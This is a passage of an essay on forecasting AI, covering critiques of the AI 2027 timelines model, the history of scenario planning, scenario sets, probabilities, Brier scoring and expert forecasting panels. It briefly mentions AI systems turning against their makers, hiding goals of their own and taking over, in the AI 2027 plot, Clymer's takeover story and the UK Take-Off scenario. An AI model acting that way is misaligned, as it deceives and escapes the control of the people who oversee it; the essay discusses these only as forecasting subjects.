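| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 130 years of work | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 134,000 years of work | 30 | 135 | 43 |

The first two rows are close to the requirements that two of the forecasters chose. The two forecasters disagreed enormously about how capable a superhuman coder must be, but on the accelerating curve their disagreement changes the date by only about eight months. The date depends mostly on the length of the first doubling and on the 10%. As titotal pointed out, the original model treated the 10% as a fixed number.

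The past data are not enough to tell whether the curve is right. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. But by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland defends acceleration mainly on conceptual grounds. He thinks an AI able to do a task that takes a person 100 years would need few new skills to do one that takes 1,000, whereas going from one day to ten is a bigger step. This seems reasonable for very long tasks, but it gives little reason to pick 10% or to start the acceleration at 15 minutes.

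Titotal also found that the write-up described the code misleadingly in places. The second method appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation ran on dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that members of the team had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The AI Futures Project announced in July 2025 that updates had pushed the forecast's median back by a year and a half, and it later replaced the graph on the website. But Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They also argued that forecasters have to use judgement where data are lacking, and that publishing an imperfect model lets other people improve it.

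Other readers disagreed about how much to demand of such a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique "phenomenal" but defends using imperfect models. Its author had already tried out the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Lifland is right that any forecast of this kind requires judgement, but titotal's stronger point is that the code and graphs made those judgements look more like measurements than they were.

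### Where the date came from

The title year came from Kokotajlo's own estimate, not from this model. Lifland told Filan that when the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AI that could automate more or less all human work. Kokotajlo thought at the time that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those. By his own account, he also drew on a very crude forerunner of one of the later models. The published timelines forecast came afterwards and helped move his median to 2028, but the team left the story in 2027, still his most likely year, rather than rewrite it. Lifland said the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning.

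So the flaws that titotal found don't refute the 2027 date, because the date never depended on the details of the model. For the same reason, the model supports the date much less than a reader would expect from all the code and graphs. If people choose a year by judgement and then build a model whose most important numbers also come from their judgement, the model's agreement with that year is weak evidence that the year is right.

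The modelling is still some evidence for the date, because it could have given a different result. Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the modelling that 2027 was implausible, and he did change his own estimate by about a year because of it. The modelling was a loose check that could catch a date badly inconsistent with the team's other beliefs but could not distinguish 2027 from 2030.

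The rest of the plot depends even less on the timelines forecast, which provides no evidence about whether China would steal a model, whether Agent-4 would turn against its makers or how a committee would vote. Support for those events comes from the other forecasts, the tabletop exercises and the writers' judgement. Someone who wants to dispute the date should start with Kokotajlo's original reason for it, his belief that AI in early 2024 lacked little besides training on long tasks.

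## The scenario as one plausible future

If AI develops much more slowly than *AI 2027* describes, *AI 2027* will have been wrong by its own standard. Writers in an older tradition judge a scenario by whether it could happen and whether thinking about it would improve someone's decisions, and they don't require it to be likely.

### Kahn's wars and Shell's oil crisis

Herman Kahn, the physicist whom many call the father of scenario analysis, worked at the RAND Corporation from 1947 to 1961 and wrote about how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. Analysts had no past wars of that kind to study, so Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, suggested that invented case histories could partly substitute for real ones. Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, quote the definition he wrote with Anthony Wiener, in which a scenario describes how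 a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

A scenario can be useful without coming true. For example, a story in which a border incident grows into a war might show officials when they could intervene, and so help them prevent such a war.

Some critics said that scenarios could be so far from reality that they misled people. Kahn replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that nobody could be sure a story was unrealistic when the future was still unknown. This is a good reply to someone who calls a scenario impossible, but a weaker one to someone who thinks it very unlikely and would rather planners spent their time on something else. Kahn's better argument was that analysts who stay with abstractions never work through the details, because no particular set of details seems worth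 the trouble. He thought working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases could be very helpful. Kokotajlo claims much the same benefit for writing out a best guess, but if Kahn was right, writing out a less likely scenario could bring it too.

The oil company Shell made scenarios famous in business. Pierre Wack, who ran its scenario work in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explained that most forecasts assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when a major change comes, which is when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

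Wack's first scenarios were not much use either. At Shell's French company, his team built four futures from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. A later set for head office varied economic growth, taxes on oil and demand for other fuels. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but they gave managers no basis for decisions.

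Wack's team then studied what each main player wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. The team concluded that the producers would hold back supply.

In September 1972, Shell's planning team showed the company's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, about two years later than it actually was. The other family assumed there would be enough oil and showed how much would have to go right. One of its scenarios, called "three-miracles", needed huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producing countries that were happy to use up their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's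 explorers gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the first miracle alone would have a 2.7% chance.

Shell's scenario planning, the most famous success of plausible scenarios, included a confident and correct prediction. Wack described the disruption family of scenarios as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team was sure that oil prices would rise sharply, though not when or by how much. He called such developments "predetermined elements" and compared them to a flood on the Ganges, where people downstream can expect high water within days of heavy rain on the upper river. His account therefore only partly supports the statement in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

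Shell's 1972 scenarios were less successful than their reputation suggests. By Wack's estimate, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that his real task was to change how managers pictured the world, and that a good document was not enough to do this.

The 1973 set did include two scenarios that the team considered illusions. These "phantom" scenarios delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, and the planners used them to work out how much Shell would regret preparing for a crisis that came late. This may be the clearest case for writing about a future one doesn't believe in, because the planners could learn the consequences of a mistake without thinking it likely.

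### What makes a story plausible

Ramirez, Lang and colleagues at Oxford University write in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They begin with what they call the ghost scenario, the future that an organisation assumes in its current plans, and write alternatives that challenge it.

Unum, a British provider of employee benefits such as income protection insurance, used the method in 2025. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI causing moderate disruption to employment. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. They then had to find a sequence of events leading to a given set of outcomes by 2040. The company produced its ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed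 mainly in what AI did to jobs and how far the government intervened. Ramirez and colleagues report that this helped executives see how the main uncertainties affected their choices. However, a strategy manager at Unum co-wrote the article, and nobody compared the result with what the executives would have decided without scenarios.

A useful scenario is judged by criteria other than likelihood, and *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual ones. A scenario should be possible, consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, rather than all being variations on one base case.

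In practice, a story is "able to happen" only if it starts from a recognisable version of the present and each event has a cause in what came before. The events must also be compatible with one another. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the example of an oil cartel that imposes an embargo and later splits up. Either event is possible, but the embargo can't continue after the split because a divided cartel couldn't enforce it. Finally, people and governments need reasons of their own for what they do. Wack's second miracle failed this test because it had the producing countries acting in their customers' interests.

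These requirements rule out a lot of bad stories, but readers have to judge whether a story meets them. Kahn wrote that to seem plausible, a scenario must match how analysts and policymakers are likely to think people behave. He also warned them against keeping to plausible or conventional behaviour, since events regularly happen that most observers would have found implausible. The two pieces of advice conflict. If readers are wrong about how governments behave, a story that is wrong in the same way can seem plausible to them. Wack made a deliberate compromise by always including a scenario without surprises. He thought such futures rarely happened, but that managers who saw only unfamiliar ones would feel threatened and reject the whole exercise.

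### Is plausibility a hidden probability?

Calling a story implausible seems to mean that it is too unlikely to bother with. Wack dismissed the three miracles partly because they were unlikely to all happen. If all such judgements work this way, writers who say that plausibility has nothing to do with probability are relying on probability without saying so.

In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) try to distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. They define a scenario as plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable". They also propose a set of indications for checking this, which they try out on scenarios for the city of Phoenix. Their approach helps make people show their evidence, but how much evidence is sufficient is a matter of degree, and it's natural to read more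 evidence as a higher probability.

*Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, by Derbyshire, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised we would be if something happened. The probabilities of rival outcomes have to add up to 100%, so if someone thinks of a new outcome and gives it 10%, the probabilities of the others must fall. But several rival outcomes can all be completely unsurprising, and they stay that way when another is added. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because assigning them requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future.

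This shows that a person can judge plausibility without a full set of probabilities. The two still seem related, since anyone who would be astonished by an event presumably thinks it unlikely. A planner might be unable to choose between 5% and 25% as the chance of a ban on large AI models and still be confident that it is well above one in a million. Calling an event "plausible" probably makes most sense as a claim that its probability is above some rough minimum. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, also doubt that the field's sharp division between the two ideas has been productive, though they present their conclusions as tentative.

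The minimum probability has to apply to each step, given the steps before it, because any detailed story is extremely unlikely as a whole. Suppose a reader accepts any step with at least a 20% chance. In a story of ten such steps, no single step is outlandish, but the chance that all ten happen could be as low as one in ten million. That hardly matters if most of the steps are filled-in details. But if the story has five core claims at 20% each, the chance that they all hold is about one in 3,000. A story can therefore be plausible at every step and still deserve very little of a planner's time, unless its outcome could also come about in many other ways.

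### A single dark story

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tells a single story about AI in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025). In the introduction, he compares himself to a mechanic making last-minute checks before the launch of Apollo 13, who would talk about what could go wrong and leave the view from space to others. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* includes this introduction in full. Clymer writes that the story is not a prediction, because he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or to be so hard to control, but he doesn't consider it pure fantasy either. He calls it his worst nightmare and a sample of the futures that are both "among the most devastating" and disturbingly plausible.

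"Sampling" is a useful word here if we remember that he picks from the worst futures he finds believable. Such a sample shows what those futures might look like, but not how common they are. Ten more stories chosen in the same way would not make a takeover more likely. Kahn had defended this kind of selection against critics who found military scenarios paranoid. He thought planners were responsible for preparing for the many unpleasant ways things could go wrong, so they naturally wrote about those most.

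Clymer wrote the story because people who hear the phrase "AI takeover" often dismiss it as insane, and he thinks they won't believe that something could happen until they can picture it. One connected account is enough to answer someone who reasonably objects, "I can't see how it would even start." Clymer's account starts from what was then the present, with the AI agents of early 2025 and the measured trend in the length of tasks they could do. But an account that helps people picture a takeover could also make them think it more likely than Clymer does.

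Clymer left his own odds out of the introduction but gave them to the podcaster Lukas Petersson. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, which he described as plausible but not likely, and gave roughly a 30% chance that AI would broadly compete with humans within a year. He said the scenario was roughly how he imagined events would go if progress were that fast and a takeover followed. When Petersson asked about one element of the plot, Clymer said that he didn't know whether it would happen and called it "just an example".

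So the story is more of a prediction than its introduction suggests. Clymer doesn't expect its premises to hold, but much of what follows is his best guess at what would happen if they did. The *AI 2027* team wrote its slowdown ending in a similar way. A reader can fairly criticise such a story for showing governments or companies responding in ways that would be unlikely under those conditions, but not because AI progressed more slowly than the story assumed.

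### Sets of contrasting scenarios

Using several contrasting scenarios together, as a *scenario set*, makes it harder to mistake one of them for the expected future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, written to help officials test their policies.

The method comes from an earlier version, published in 2023, to which more than 70 experts contributed. The team chose five very important and very uncertain factors and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed incoherent or implausible, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so even a quite likely combination could be dropped for being uninteresting.

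For the 2026 version, the team kept the same general approach but rewrote all the scenarios. There are now six factors: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. Each is scored from one to five, which gives 15,625 possible combinations. The table shows the scenarios the team built from them.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Work | Security and politics |
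|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable job losses | Freely available models narrow the gap with the best ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Many new jobs and an economic boom | Allies agree on safety standards |
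| Transformation Economy | The same | AI displaces a large share of office workers | Profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses | The US and China race, and AIs hide goals of their own |

The pairs are useful because they separate the technology from its effects. An official who assumes that equally capable AI must always affect jobs in the same way can test that assumption by comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy. The Government Office for Science acknowledges a gap in the set. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use, and none of the five is mainly about a future in which law, cost or public distrust keeps very capable AI from spreading.

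The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to the nine yes-or-no conditions behind its 512 combinations. It kept those that mattered for major decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because it saw them largely as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. In 2026, the British team gave job losses their own scale to avoid confusing how much people use AI with how that use affects employment. Both choices are reasonable, but the British set will be more useful to a labour ministry.

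The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* organises five scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Each scenario has a list of assumptions, a story told in stages and two endings. In the Plateau scenario, progress has nearly stalled by 2027, when the leading company makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than anyone has used before. In one ending, the result disappoints, investors leave, and society gradually puts modest AI to good use. In the other, the attempt succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model to the public, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. Both endings follow from the same decision, so a policymaker can see what depends on a technical result that nobody knows in advance.

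The Centre's drafts assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but outside reviewers persuaded the team that a long standoff was also possible, and it published both endings. The 20 expert reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the two approaches are not entirely separate.

Both groups declined to say how likely their scenarios are. The British team put the question outside its scope, and the Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. Both still make some judgements of likelihood. One of the Centre's main takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The British team expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and even its lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than that of 2026. These judgements are forecasts, and a reader who wants to hold either group to account could start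 with them.

It is less obvious how to judge a set of scenarios afterwards, but one test is whether it included what happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates scenarios from rules about how actors behave, and ran it on six countries as they stood in January 2021. Its scenarios contained wars between five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries, including all three pairs that were at war by January 2026. In a similar exercise on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The results are encouraging, though the researchers wrote the rules already knowing what had happened. A set's breadth matters too, because one with all fifteen pairs at war would also have included those three wars but would have been useless.

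### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate researchers argued for a long time about whether to give scenarios likelihoods. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gave none of them a likelihood and maintained that some of the uncertainty can't be quantified because it comes from things nobody has thought to include.

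In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in the journal Nature, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that to combat global warming, we must first assess how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

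The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises a strong practical argument for Schneider's side. Officials have to decide how much to spend on each danger, so if experts won't supply probabilities, officials will make up their own, without experts' techniques for controlling well-known biases. The most tempting shortcut is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2009) reports that some practitioners recommend this so that managers prepare for every scenario.

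Giving every scenario the same probability is a harmless way to make managers read them all, but it is arbitrary as an estimate. Giving each of the five British AI scenarios 20%, for example, puts slow progress at 40%, continued progress at 40% and a take-off at 20%, only because the team wrote two scenarios for each of the first two and one for the third. A second take-off scenario would raise that share to a third without any new evidence about AI.

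Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave the fullest reply in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They argue that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. An agreed set of probabilities might then be badly wrong and lead governments to prepare for too narrow a range of futures. It might not resolve much disagreement either, since politicians tend to believe the experts whose numbers suit their existing priorities.

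Lempert and colleagues object to only some probabilities. Researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing models with temperature records going back to 1856. Future emissions are harder to estimate because they depend on politics, technology and economic growth, which affect one another and may not follow the patterns of the last century. AI scenarios contain a similar mixture. Past trends help us predict next year's computing power, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the United States and China will sign a treaty.

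They propose starting from a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of plausible futures, see how the policy performs in each, and pick out the futures where it fails. They then look for cheap ways to protect against those failures. They consider probability only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

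Suppose a safety programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage in a take-off but none in any other future. If money is all that matters, the programme is worth buying when the chance of a take-off is above 10%. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 60% can agree to buy it without settling their disagreement. But if their estimates are 2% and 30%, they have only learned exactly where they disagree, and they still need a probability. Lempert and colleagues accept that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, and that the usual one is probably better when science can set firm limits on a problem or when there are few ways to hedge.

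The dispute continues, as the title of the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) suggests. For AI, part of it is about what should be given a probability. A probability for the whole of Augmented Growth would mean little, because that exact story is nearly certain not to happen and the British team expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. But the three levels of capability behind the stories are separate outcomes with a date, so with slightly sharper definitions experts could give each a probability without changing the stories. That would meet much of Schneider's objection. Lempert and colleagues' warning that people treat such numbers as more solid than they are would still apply.

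Even with good probabilities, the choice of which scenarios to keep would depend on the decision being made. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, compares two users of emissions scenarios. A port manager, who can't affect the climate, may reasonably ignore the scenarios with the highest emissions if alarmed governments would probably act before emissions got that high. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't ignore them for that reason, because it would be assuming strict cuts in order to conclude that strict cuts were unnecessary.

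The British AI scenarios avoid this circle by assuming that the UK government takes no new action. Any probability that experts gave them would therefore be the chance of a take-off, or of mass job losses, if the government took no new action. An insurer that wants to know what will happen by 2030 would need a probability that includes the effect of the government's likely response.

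## Probabilities on separate questions instead of a story

Some forecasters would drop scenarios and put probabilities on precise questions instead. Philip Tetlock, the best-known advocate of this approach, held his first forecasting tournament in 1984. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020) reports that in a later tournament Tetlock's best volunteers scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

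### Writing a question that someone can settle

By Scoblic and Tetlock's test, a question is precise enough if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI transform mathematics?" fails. "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030?" is much better, since there are only seven such problems, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask who decides that a problem is solved and how much human help is allowed.

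The Forecasting Research Institute put a version of this question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records in past tournaments. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains the question's criteria. AI's contribution counts if five specialists would agree that it is original, important and probably impossible without AI. The problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, recognizes the solution, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The panel's median for 2030 was about 20%.

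A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, came in November 2026 with the help of AI. Under the two-year rule, Clay can't recognise it before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 should still be no. Someone who answered yes because they expected AI to manage this by 2027 would be wrong, even though they were right about AI. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, has its own version with no two-year wait, but the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result, so the same proof could settle one question and not the other.

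Definitions can also move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The researchers' median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

### Scoring two forecasters

The *Brier score* is a common measure of accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table shows scores for two invented forecasters on four invented events, each of which would need a more detailed definition in practice.

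| Event by the end of 2027 | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Score | Cautious forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long coding tasks | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Congress requires AI companies to have licences | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| An AI company doubles its yearly revenue | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Robots do housework in 100,000 US homes | No | 90% | 0.81 | 70% | 0.49 |
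| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.19 |

The bold forecaster was closer on three of the four questions but has the worse average score, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. Four questions are far too few to show which forecaster is better. If a fifth went the way both expected, they would be tied, and a sixth like it would put the bold forecaster ahead. Over many questions, the bold forecaster will score better if the outcomes that both favour happen more than 80% of the time.

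Exaggerating a probability worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by saying 90%. Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but gives no information about which half. The Brier score also rewards what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls "resolution", giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

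### The case for separate questions

Errors are easy to see in a forecast that gives a number and a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. If the experts had predicted only that AI would become "much better at hard programming problems" around 2030, people could still disagree about whether the forecast was wrong.

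Numbers also show how confident a forecaster is. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 NATO analysts what probabilities they attached to common phrases. "Probable" could mean 30% to one person and 80% to another, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*. Scenario writers who call an event "plausible" leave at least as much room for misunderstanding.

Another advantage is that many people's probabilities can be averaged into one forecast. There is no comparable way to average a story that ends in a treaty with one that ends in a war. If we average our two forecasters' probabilities on each question, the combined forecast scores 0.19, better than the 0.20 that they average separately. Because the score uses squared errors, a combined forecast can never do worse than the average of its members' scores, though it can easily do worse than its best members. *FutureEval Summer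 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters roughly tied with ten human professionals, while a team of all 274 AI forecasters lost by about 12 points per question.

Finally, separate questions don't depend on a plot. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of a model keeps the race close, and the close race makes it harder for the committee to slow down. A reader who doubts the theft has some reason to doubt everything after it. In a survey, the same reader can assign a 10% probability to the theft and 50% to a dangerous AI, and others can dispute either number while accepting the other.

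### How the AI surveys work

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Five questions were about scores on tests related to AI research, four were about whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models, and others covered revenue and public concern. Even in this survey, a story partly shaped the choice of questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the topics reflect something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to rapid progress and serious risks.

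One question had no answer because OpenAI dropped "persuasion" from its list of risks in April 2025. The starting figure given to forecasters for the revenue question relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, though the company had grown a good deal by December. The median forecaster came close on most of the tests but expected only about half the actual revenue. Most of the forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median therefore reflects the view of a particular community rather than of AI experts in general.

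LEAP chose its members more carefully and surveys them every month. Because its members give probabilities, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) could work out that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel can also repeat a question to see whether opinions have changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 53% of the experts thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, up from 38% of the same experts nine months earlier.

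### Does the expert panel give scenarios probabilities?

LEAP gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23% was therefore a forecast of the panelists' choices, not a probability of rapid progress.

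Titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model, explained why predicting the share of the panel that will report rapid progress is different from giving its probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, but she also expects 20% to say so if it doesn't. The share she should predict is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Some panelists probably gave their own probability instead, and at least one admitted it, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

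The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report but defended the question. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which description came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the forecasts can be scored. Titotal thought this was reasonable but would have also asked for the experts' own probabilities. A high answer might come from someone who expects rapid progress or from someone who expects the panel to judge badly. Forecasters often have to choose between the question they care about and one they can score.

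In its survey of economists, the same institute did ask directly, which produced the 47% for moderate progress, the 14% for rapid progress and 39% for slow progress. But these are probabilities of the closest match, so anyone expecting less progress than the slow description still had to choose it. Bouchard considered that description very optimistic, partly because it includes robots unloading dishwashers in some homes, and put the chance of AI reaching it by 2030 well below 0.1%. All three descriptions list what AI can do and include no companies, thefts or committee votes, so the surveys give probabilities for levels of progress rather than for stories.

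### What the numbers leave out

Forecasters can only assign probabilities to questions that someone has thought to ask. In one of Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises, players used AI to build lie detectors, a possibility that his team hadn't considered and that a survey would probably have missed too. AI helps a little by making forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) have also automated the writing of questions, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. More questions should leave fewer gaps, but someone still has to notice which questions matter.

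Precise questions also tend to be narrow and about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock admit that no forecaster can say how much China will "threaten US interests", because nobody can define a threat or an interest exactly enough. They add that even the best forecasters do little better than chance when predicting three to five years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) is less pessimistic. It notes that Tetlock's early research found that forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but that this research had no data showing that longer forecasts are futile. The value of LEAP's forecasts for 2040 is therefore uncertain.

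Separate probabilities may also leave unclear how likely two events are to happen together. If mass layoffs and a financial crash each have a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 50%. A finance ministry would care a great deal about the difference. Forecasters can fill this gap by answering conditional questions about how likely one event is if another happens. METR (2025), for example, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

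Conditional answers let readers check forecasts for consistency. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the economists' median forecasts for annual US growth in 2030 were 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighted by the probabilities the economists gave to each rate of progress, these average about 2.5%, the same as their unconditional forecast. Medians don't have to average out this neatly, but the result suggests that the economists' forecasts were consistent. The conditional answers also showed that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, rather than how soon it will arrive.

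But even a coherent set of probabilities may not help anyone decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecasts differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices. They also want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. The evidence to wait for can differ by policy. Governments can help workers in response to actual layoffs, but they should adjust security measures in response to new capabilities.

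Asking what will happen if a policy is adopted is an unreliable way to learn its effects, because the answer can also reflect the conditions that led to the policy. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, forecasters might think an AI disaster more likely if Congress passes a strict safety law, because Congress would probably pass one only after a serious scare. Forecasters could compare worlds that had the same scare with and without the law, but each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. AI forecasters could work through them all, though Alexander reports that AI has been weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

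Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Economists thought a retraining programme would raise labour force participation by one percentage point in a world of rapid AI progress, but gave the programme only a 10% chance of being adopted, so nobody will probably ever find out whether they were right about its effect.

### Turning stories into indicators

Scoblic and Tetlock suggest using the two methods together. Planners write contrasting scenarios and, for each, a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest whether the world is heading toward it. Forecasters then put probabilities on those questions, and the planners adjust the weight they give each scenario as the probabilities change. For a RAND scenario of a "triumphant" China in 2050, for example, the questions include whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would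 grow by more than 10% in 2023. The US Navy could learn something from a rise in the first forecast from 10% to 20%, even before anything had happened on the island. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified version of the method, in which forecasters predict measurable quantities relevant to big-picture scenarios.

Suppose a government has three stories about AI. In the first, progress plateaus and disappointed investors leave. In the second, AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. In the third, AI takes over most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The government's analysts initially give these stories weights of 30%, 50% and 20%.

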